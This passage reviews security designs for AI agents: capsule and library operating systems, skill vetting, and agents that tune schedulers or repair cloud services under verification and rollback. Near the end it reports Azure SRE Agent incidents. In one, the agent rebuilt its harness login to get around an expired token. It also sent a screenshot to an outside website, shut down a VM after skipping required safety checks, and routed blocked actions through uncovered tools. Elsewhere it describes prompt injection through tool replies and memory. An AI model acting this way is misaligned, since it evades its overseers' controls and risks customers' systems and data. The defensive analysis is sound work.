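The developer's manifest is already hard to reconcile with that limit. `ApplyPatch` lets the agent write a program, and `RunUnitTest` runs it. The ban keeps the program out of the capsule, but the tests have to run somewhere, and the paper does not settle where. If they run in a conventional sandbox on the system's side, AgenticOS needs the same sandbox as today's coding agents. If they run in another capsule, somebody has to rewrite the test runner and the project's libraries to work without `open` or `fork`.

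Narrow functions can also combine to leak data. In the paper's example, an agent fetches some data, has a model summarise it, writes the summary to a document and uploads the document, and each of these calls is legitimate. Zhao and colleagues would look for such chains in advance, label the data and ask a person to approve risky ones. These are information-flow control methods, and they lead to the same label creep.

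Applying least privilege through a manifest also requires predicting what the agent will need, a problem Steinder and Franke raise about agents that discover services as they reason. If a repair unexpectedly needed a server's log, the capsule would have no function for reading it. Zhao and colleagues suggest observing agents during development to help write their manifests, which would catch common needs but not unusual ones. The operator could also stop the agent, extend the manifest and build a new capsule. Agent libOS is more flexible because the operator can grant another capability while the agent runs.

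### A larger trusted computing base

The Ghost Kernel is small by design, but the guarantee also depends on the Logic Shutter, Weaver, the gateway and the library of functions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the library contains an undocumented function for raw file access. Weaver could copy it into a capsule, which would let the agent bypass the checks.

They propose splitting the Logic Shutter into isolated parts for files, web requests, models and policy, so that a bug in one would not expose the others. They would also write it in a memory-safe language, verify the most important code and require every library component to be signed. Agent libOS has an even larger trusted base, which includes Python, the database, the software that carries out each operation and the whole host system.

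Agents today already depend on a sizeable trusted base. *AgentKernel*, which proposes a security layer beneath agents, points out that identity checks, content filters, memory stores and policy engines now come as separate packages with incompatible labels. An attacker who gets past one can undermine the assumptions the others rely on. A single layer would be easier to analyse if it replaced these packages, but if companies installed it alongside them, the trusted base would grow.

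### Adapting existing software

Ordinary programs cannot run unmodified in an AgenticOS capsule. Zhao and colleagues would convert software gradually, starting with single functions that are easy to describe and check, such as producing a report from a table. They would leave existing applications in place for people to use.

Zhang's work on Git, the version-control program, gives an idea of the effort involved. Git's options and configuration can start other programs or change where data goes, so a filter for dangerous commands would miss a lot. Agent libOS offers separate operations for inspecting a repository, changing it locally and exchanging changes with servers already in its configuration. An agent cannot copy a new repository from the internet or supply its own options. To make a change, it must present a token from an earlier read, and the runtime refuses the change if the repository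 has changed since then. These operations cover only part of one program, and an agent allowed to run Python can still start Git directly with the host account's rights.

Steinder and Franke expect the new layer to extend existing systems, as happened with cloud computing. Kubernetes, which manages many cloud services, runs its workloads inside Linux namespaces rather than replacing Linux. They propose 13 basic abstractions for agents and describe open-source prototypes of some of them on current cloud platforms. They think the main thing the field lacks is agreement, since an agent written for one framework does not run on another, and one framework's tools cannot audit another's permissions.

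### Who vets a new skill?

AgenticOS lets agents help write new skills but not install them. A skill must declare what it uses, pass Weaver's analysis, and come with tests and evidence that its code matches its declaration. Someone must then approve it before the system signs and registers it, but the paper does not specify who.

According to Pirch and colleagues, marketplaces offer over a million skills for OpenClaw-style agents, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. Reviewing a million skills at half an hour each would take 500,000 hours. Models could do most of the reviews, but they would have to read text that an attacker may have written to mislead them.

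Agent libOS needs less vetting because a skill or self-written tool gains no rights over existing resources. A malicious skill can still misuse rights the agent already has, for instance by leading the agent to deploy a bad version of `dates-app` when the task allows deployment. Vetting matters most for skills that come with new rights. AgenticOS creates more such skills because it turns skills into parts of the system.

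### Are established protections enough?

Pirch and colleagues think that many of the flaws they found have well-known remedies. Each of the four assistants they tested had some of the protections that operating systems use, and the team expects that combining these would improve security without new research.

Ten of the 16 attacks, including all five on the sandbox, were blocked by at least one of the four agents. No agent blocked the other six, although IronClaw avoided four of them because it lacked the features involved. In some of these six, a skill ran code it had downloaded, read another skill's private file, overwrote the agent's memory or evaded the audit. In the others, a user obtained another user's secret or had the agent message a stranger. This suggests that combining existing protections could stop at most ten of the 16 attacks, and perhaps fewer, since protections from different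 products may not work together. Most of the remaining six have familiar remedies that the developers had not built, such as separate storage for each user and restrictions on whom the agent may contact.

*AgentKernel* argues that a conventional kernel checks the wrong things, because an instruction planted in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. In its example, one agent reviews a proposed code change with a hostile comment attached and saves a summary to memory. Another agent later retrieves the summary as trusted information and deploys malicious code, though the kernel may have permitted every file access along the way.

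Pirch and colleagues largely accept this point. They say that isolating tools is not enough, and suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs. Both sides therefore want software above the kernel that tracks whose text an agent has read. They disagree mainly about whether that software needs to be a new operating system. An agent can have separate contexts and labelled memory while still using Linux.

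Replacing the general interface altogether would help coding agents least, because they would still depend on a conventional sandbox for most of their work. An office assistant that reads certain folders, fills in forms and sends messages to known people is a better candidate, because a few dozen specific functions might cover nearly everything it does. A company could try such an interface inside an ordinary virtual machine, so a mistake in it would not expose the host.

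## Can agents manage a computer system within fixed limits?

The agents discussed so far work on computers that somebody else configures and maintains. Companies have begun giving agents that job too, which can include restarting failed services, adjusting kernel settings or even replacing parts of the kernel.

The idea of a computer system that manages itself is older than language models. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to run by hand. They proposed systems that would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves, while administrators set the goals. The term "autonomic" comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort.

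In one design, a manager program repeats a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. If a website slows down, the manager might measure the delay, trace it to an overloaded server, decide to add another server and start it. Engineers usually wrote the rules for such decisions, so they knew in advance what the manager could do. A language model can plan a repair that those rules don't include, which makes it more useful but harder to limit.

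### The powers that maintenance needs

An agent can fix a test from inside a sandbox, but to tune or repair the machine it has to change the system that enforces the sandbox. For example, an agent normally needs administrator rights to replace Linux's scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which process runs next on each processor core. With those rights, it could also remove its own restrictions or rewrite the logs.

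In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code every permission and asked it to write a simple scheduler, starting from an empty folder. One of three attempts succeeded. It took 33 minutes and 221 model calls, and cost $6. An expert would typically need five minutes. The resulting scheduler was slower than Linux's own on some workloads, and the agent could have crashed the machine while testing it.

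Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues (2026) saw similar problems in *TuxBot* when they let an agent tune a database server through a terminal. The agent took processor cores offline and changed how the system schedules disk access. Nobody had attacked either agent, but an attacker could cause worse problems because a maintenance agent reads logs and process names, which may contain text from outsiders.

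### From a proposal to a permanent change

In most recent designs, the model can propose a change but lacks the rights to make it. Ordinary code checks the proposal, and a separate component with the necessary rights tries the change on a small part of the system, then keeps or undoes it depending on measured results. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, recommends two parts of this arrangement: verifying an agent's actions against the live system and enforcing properties that allow rollback.

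Suppose the developer's company has 20 build servers with four processor cores each. Every night, each server runs 40 test jobs, of which 39 need one minute of processor time and one needs ten. Linux's default scheduler shares the cores about equally, so each job gets a tenth of a core and the short jobs all finish after ten minutes. By then the long job has had only one minute of processor time. It runs alone for another nine while three cores are idle, so the batch takes 19 minutes. An agent could improve this as follows:

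1. The agent reads the performance records and finds the three idle cores.
2. It writes a scheduler that runs each job to completion, longest first. The long job starts immediately on one core, and the other three finish 30 short jobs in ten minutes. All four cores then finish the last nine in three more minutes, so the batch should take 13 minutes.
3. Ordinary code checks the program. The kernel's verifier confirms that it uses only memory it may use and never runs forever. Another check finds that short jobs would never run if long ones kept arriving, a fault called starvation. The agent adds a rule that moves jobs forward as they wait, and the program passes.
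4. A virtual machine runs a copy of the batch under the new scheduler. The result is good, so the checking software signs the program.
5. A deployment program, which has the administrator rights that the agent lacks, verifies the signature and loads the scheduler on one of the 20 servers. Engineers call this a canary release.
6. Monitoring software compares that server with the other 19 for three nights. If the batch takes about 13 minutes and nothing else suffers, the other servers get the new scheduler too. Otherwise the software unloads it, and Linux goes back to the default.

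The monitoring software should run on another machine, because a bad scheduler might never give it any processor time. As a safeguard, Linux also unloads a custom scheduler that leaves a process waiting too long.

### SchedCP

Zheng and colleagues' own system, SchedCP, works in much the same way. A model decides what to optimise, while SchedCP monitors the system and carries out changes. SchedCP is a tool server that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. It supplies performance data, starting with low-overhead summaries, keeps a library of schedulers with records of how well each has worked, and verifies new schedulers.

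The schedulers are eBPF programs, which run inside the kernel. Since version 6.12, Linux has had a feature called sched_ext that lets such a program act as the scheduler. SchedCP checks each one in three stages:

1. The kernel's eBPF verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and terminates.
2. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, looks for scheduling faults such as starvation and unfairness.
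3. A small virtual machine runs the program to test its correctness and speed.

A program that passes gets a signed token for a canary release. SchedCP automatically reverses the release if performance drops. The agent never needs administrator rights.

Zheng and colleagues tested SchedCP with an agent built on Claude Code and Claude Opus 4. They ran each case three times and compared the average results with those of Linux's default scheduler.

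| Workload | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | Chose and configured existing schedulers | 1.63 times as fast at first, 1.79 times after refinement |
| schbench, a scheduler benchmark | Chose an existing scheduler after three refinements | 2.11 times better p99 latency, 1.60 times the throughput |
| Eight kinds of batch job | Wrote a new scheduler that runs the longest job first | 20% lower average latency |

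The p99 latency is the time within which 99% of requests finish. The largest gains came from schedulers that people had written, so only the batch jobs were a test of generated code. Each batch had 39 short tasks and one long one, as in the build server example.

Generating a scheduler took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45, about a thirteenth of the time and money that Claude Code had needed on its own. But the agent had a library of working schedulers, while the Claude Code figures come from one successful run that started from an empty folder. The evaluation, which Zheng and colleagues call preliminary, measured speed and cost but not how many harmful schedulers the three stages would catch, so the design's safety remains largely untested.

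*MorphSched* (2026) focuses on generating complete schedulers. Its agent first measures the workload under the default scheduler to set a goal, then searches for programs that the eBPF verifier will accept. Models often fail at this step because a scheduler needs code inside the kernel and a matching program outside it.

### Why a safe change can still be a bad one

Suppose one of the build servers also runs a small website, and each request needs five milliseconds of processor time. The longest-first scheduler runs the waiting test jobs before any web request, so a visitor may wait minutes for a page. The verifier's proof that the program uses memory safely and terminates is still correct, and so is the starvation check, since every request eventually runs.

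The verifier proves something about the program alone, whatever jobs arrive. Whether the new scheduler is better also depends on the jobs. If *T*(*p*, *W*) is the time that scheduler *p* takes to finish workload *W*, the company wants

*T*(new, *W*) < *T*(old, *W*).

The program does not contain *W*, so nobody can prove this from the code. The company has to measure it in a trial, which covers only the workloads that occur during that trial. If a harmful case appears with probability *p* on each server each night, a trial of *n* server-nights misses it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, a three-night trial on one server has a 99.4% chance of missing a case that appears once in 500 server-nights.

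The trial also has to measure the right metrics. In one test by Liargkovas and colleagues, an automatic tuner set a server's minimum processor speed above its maximum. The server still handled 498,000 requests per second, close to its target of 500,000, but p99 latency was about ten times its value near the start of the run. A canary release judged by throughput alone would have kept that setting.

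### Agents that tune the kernel

Changing a scheduler's numeric settings is less risky than replacing the scheduler, and an agent can change them while a service runs. *An Expert in Residence* (2025), from Columbia University's DAPLab, presents an agent that tunes Linux's Completely Fair Scheduler, which was the default until recently. The project's page, *LumOS* (2025), gives two examples of the settings: the period in which every waiting process should get a turn, and the minimum length of a turn.

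The agent achieved lower p99 latency than Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses past trials to predict which setting to try next. Its latency was 5% lower when both tuned one setting and 7.1% lower when they tuned two. It also adapted faster when the workload changed. Overall, the agent did 2.98% better than a human expert. These margins are small, and beating one expert by 3% does not show that the agent is better than experts in general.

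DAPLab describes several limits on the agent. The agent proposes values through tools that accept only certain settings, and software on the host checks units, ranges and conflicts between settings. The host applies a change provisionally, measures the effect and then commits or reverts it. Policies can require a person's approval, and a log records each step. *An Expert in Residence* only proposes the approval gates and the commit-or-revert step, so its performance figures do not test them.

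TuxBot, a later system from the same university, extends this approach to up to 41 Linux settings for scheduling, processor power, memory, networking and disks. A fast model proposes changes every few seconds, and a slower one occasionally revises the strategy. Neither model can write to the kernel. A validator accepts only settings on a list, checks their values and applies them. If a write fails, the previous configuration stays in place, and TuxBot restores the original settings when it exits.

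Liargkovas and colleagues tested TuxBot on 13 workloads, using two Gemini models from 2025. After tuning, performance averaged 72.5% better than with Linux's default settings, and each session cost about $0.20. MLOS, the strongest competitor without a language model, made performance 31.9% worse than the defaults. TuxBot's result was therefore 153% better than MLOS's, the figure Liargkovas and colleagues emphasise.

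Two workloads account for most of that difference. On Xapian, a search engine, and Memcached, a cache, MLOS chose settings that made requests pile up, and the services did not recover during the session. Without those two, TuxBot improved performance by 87.2% and MLOS by 50.5%, which reduces TuxBot's advantage to about 24%.

All the tuners in this comparison applied their changes through the same checked interface. The validator must therefore have accepted the settings that disabled Xapian and Memcached, and TuxBot avoided the problem because its models chose better settings. A manipulated model could choose the same settings as MLOS, and the validator would probably accept them. The list of settings still limits the damage, since no permitted value can, for example, read a file or send data out.

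### LDOS and learned policies

In these systems, a language model occasionally adjusts the operating system, and conventional code makes the thousands of small decisions in between. LDOS (Learning Directed Operating System), which four American universities are developing, would instead use machine learning for those small decisions, such as which process to run next. The article *LDOS*, published by SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes the plan.

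LDOS would train its policies offline on records of real and synthetic workloads, then load them into the kernel without a restart. Monitors in the kernel would check whether applications get what they need, and the system would retrain any policy that performs poorly. One motivating example is a household robot that navigates well until somebody starts an object-detection program. The operating system then misses the navigation program's deadlines, although the hardware is fast enough to run both programs.

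A learned policy of this kind has less freedom than an agent. A scheduling policy can output only scheduling decisions, and it reads measurements instead of text, so it isn't exposed to prompt injection. But it makes decisions too fast for anyone to approve or reject each one, and the LDOS team warns that its mistakes can be catastrophic. The team is working on ways to verify policies during training, and has done this for network congestion control, among other things. LDOS as a whole is still a plan, and its parts run on Linux for now.

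### What rollback can restore

All these designs depend on being able to undo a change. One way is to restore a checkpoint, a copy of the state saved before the change. But restoring a checkpoint of a whole machine also erases legitimate changes that other people have made since, such as customers' orders.

A log avoids this by recording only what the agent changes. The system writes down each action and the value it will replace before the agent acts, because a crash just after an unlogged action would leave a change with no record of how to reverse it. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agents, borrows this method from databases and marks each entry as incomplete or complete. After a crash, the incomplete entries show which actions may have taken effect only partly.

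The system must undo logged changes in reverse order. If an agent raises the number of copies of a service from three to five and later to eight, the log contains the old values three and five. Restoring them in the order they were written would leave five copies, while reverse order returns the service to its original three.

Even a perfect log restores only what the system controls.

| Change | How to reverse it | What may remain |
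|---|---|---|
| A kernel setting | Write the old value | Requests that piled up in the meantime |
| An edited file | Restore the old copy | Decisions by anyone who read the new version |
| A stopped server | Start it again | Lost memory contents and interrupted requests |
| An order for goods | Cancel or return it | Fees, delays and a record at the seller |
| A sent message | Send a correction | The recipient has read it |
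| A leaked key | Revoke it | Data that somebody has already copied |

In the Xapian case, described in the first row, the backlog kept the service slow even after the tuner changed the bad setting. A system that reverts a setting therefore also has to confirm that the service has recovered.

For orders and payments, the usual remedy is a compensating action such as a refund. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies this to agents using the Saga pattern from 1987, which divides a long process into steps and gives each a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order. A refund creates a new state acceptable to the people involved rather than restoring the old one.

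*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to make agents faster. A fast model guesses the agent's next action and starts it early, while a slower model decides what the action should be. This is safe only if the system can reverse a wrong guess, so the paper rules out actions such as permanently deleting records. Kernel settings are suitable because the slower model can overwrite them. In DAPLab's tuning experiments, adding the fast model cut the time to reach good settings from about 200 seconds to 10–15 seconds.

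If nothing can reverse or compensate for an effect, the system has to hold it back. For example, it can queue an outgoing message until the trial ends, much as Sandlock keeps file changes in a separate directory until somebody accepts them. But this doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue.

### STRATUS: repairs that leave nothing worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets agents repair failures in cloud services using only actions that can be undone. Its detection and diagnosis agents can only read, while a mitigation agent carries out repairs and an undo agent reverses them. STRATUS refuses any action it cannot undo, or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, if the mitigation agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

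STRATUS also requires that a repair not leave the system worse off. It calculates the severity of a state *s* as

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees, *L* the number of unhealthy machines and each *w* a positive weight. A total outage has infinite severity. The mitigation agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the state before a transaction and compares it with the state afterwards. It keeps the changes if

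*μ*(after) ≤ *μ*(before),

and otherwise undoes them all. Severity therefore cannot rise from one completed transaction to the next, so by induction it never exceeds its value when STRATUS detected the failure. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly.

The guarantee does not cover what happens during a transaction. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before STRATUS restores the original state. The service's users experience this rise, but the proof compares only the severity before and after the transaction, which is 15 both times.

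The severity formula also misses some kinds of harm. A repair that exposed customers' data might trigger no alert, so STRATUS would keep it. A repair that switched off the alerts would even look like an improvement, so the agent must not be able to change them. Because alerts can miss problems, STRATUS also checks that user requests succeed and that the system's components are healthy before it decides a repair is finished.

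Chen and colleagues measured the value of undo on 13 repair problems from the benchmark AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |

Retrying hardly helped unless STRATUS first removed the effects of the failed attempt. This is good evidence that undo makes an agent more capable as well as safer, although the sample is small. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. In eight ITBench problems, it cleared the fault by restarting the affected programs, but many real faults would return after a restart.

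Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when an application keeps its own state or deals with outside systems. Their rules for recognising destructive commands may also miss some. The proof assumes that undo works, so it no longer applies if the rules miss one.

### A year of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs problems in customers' cloud services. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe a year of running the agent in production and report four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

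| What the agent did | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|
| When its GitHub token expired, it read its harness's source code, rebuilt the login process and got a researcher to complete it | Moved the harness and the handling of credentials outside the agent's environment |
| Unable to read a screenshot, it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition website | Blocked outgoing connections by default, at a boundary the agent cannot change |
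| It found a customer's credential, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note not to use it | Began an internal trial of software that removes secrets from tool results |
| It shut down a virtual machine after completing three of five required safety checks | Requires a person to approve every change |

In the original design, the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote were all on one machine. Microsoft now runs the model's code and tools in a separate microVM for each agent, and keeps the agent loop, the policy and the credentials outside it. Microsoft's credential broker gives tools such as `git` a single-use placeholder tied to one tool call, destination and operation, whereas Claude Code's placeholders last for a session.

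These controls would not have stopped the agent from shutting down the virtual machine, because it was allowed to do that. The logging service had failed after the third check, and the agent relied on its memory of a past case in which a shutdown had been safe. If ordinary code had counted the checks and blocked the shutdown until all five had passed, the agent could not have skipped any. That works for a known procedure, but an agent investigating unfamiliar failures will often act without a fixed list of checks.

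Microsoft currently lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve each change, and blocks deletions. Microsoft considers this safe but too crude, because it treats restarting a test machine the same as shutting down a critical one. The company is building a separate guard that would rate each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would then run without approval. This could reduce approval fatigue, but the design is unfinished, and Microsoft gives no error rates.

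The product's documentation, Microsoft's *execute mitigations*, describes a looser rule. Customers start in Review mode, in which a person approves the actions the agent proposes, and can later switch to Autonomous mode. The article may describe a newer rule or only Microsoft's own use of the agent, so customers would need to find out which rule applies to them.

A whole team shares one agent, so a junior employee could use it as a confused deputy to make changes they have no right to make. Microsoft therefore sets the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to the role of the person asking. According to Microsoft's documentation, only an administrator can lend the agent a permission it lacks, and the action fails if the administrator lacks that permission too.

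Microsoft also describes gaps that it recently found and closed. The agent could carry out an action that was blocked in one tool through another route that the hooks did not cover. A tool server could also expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change.
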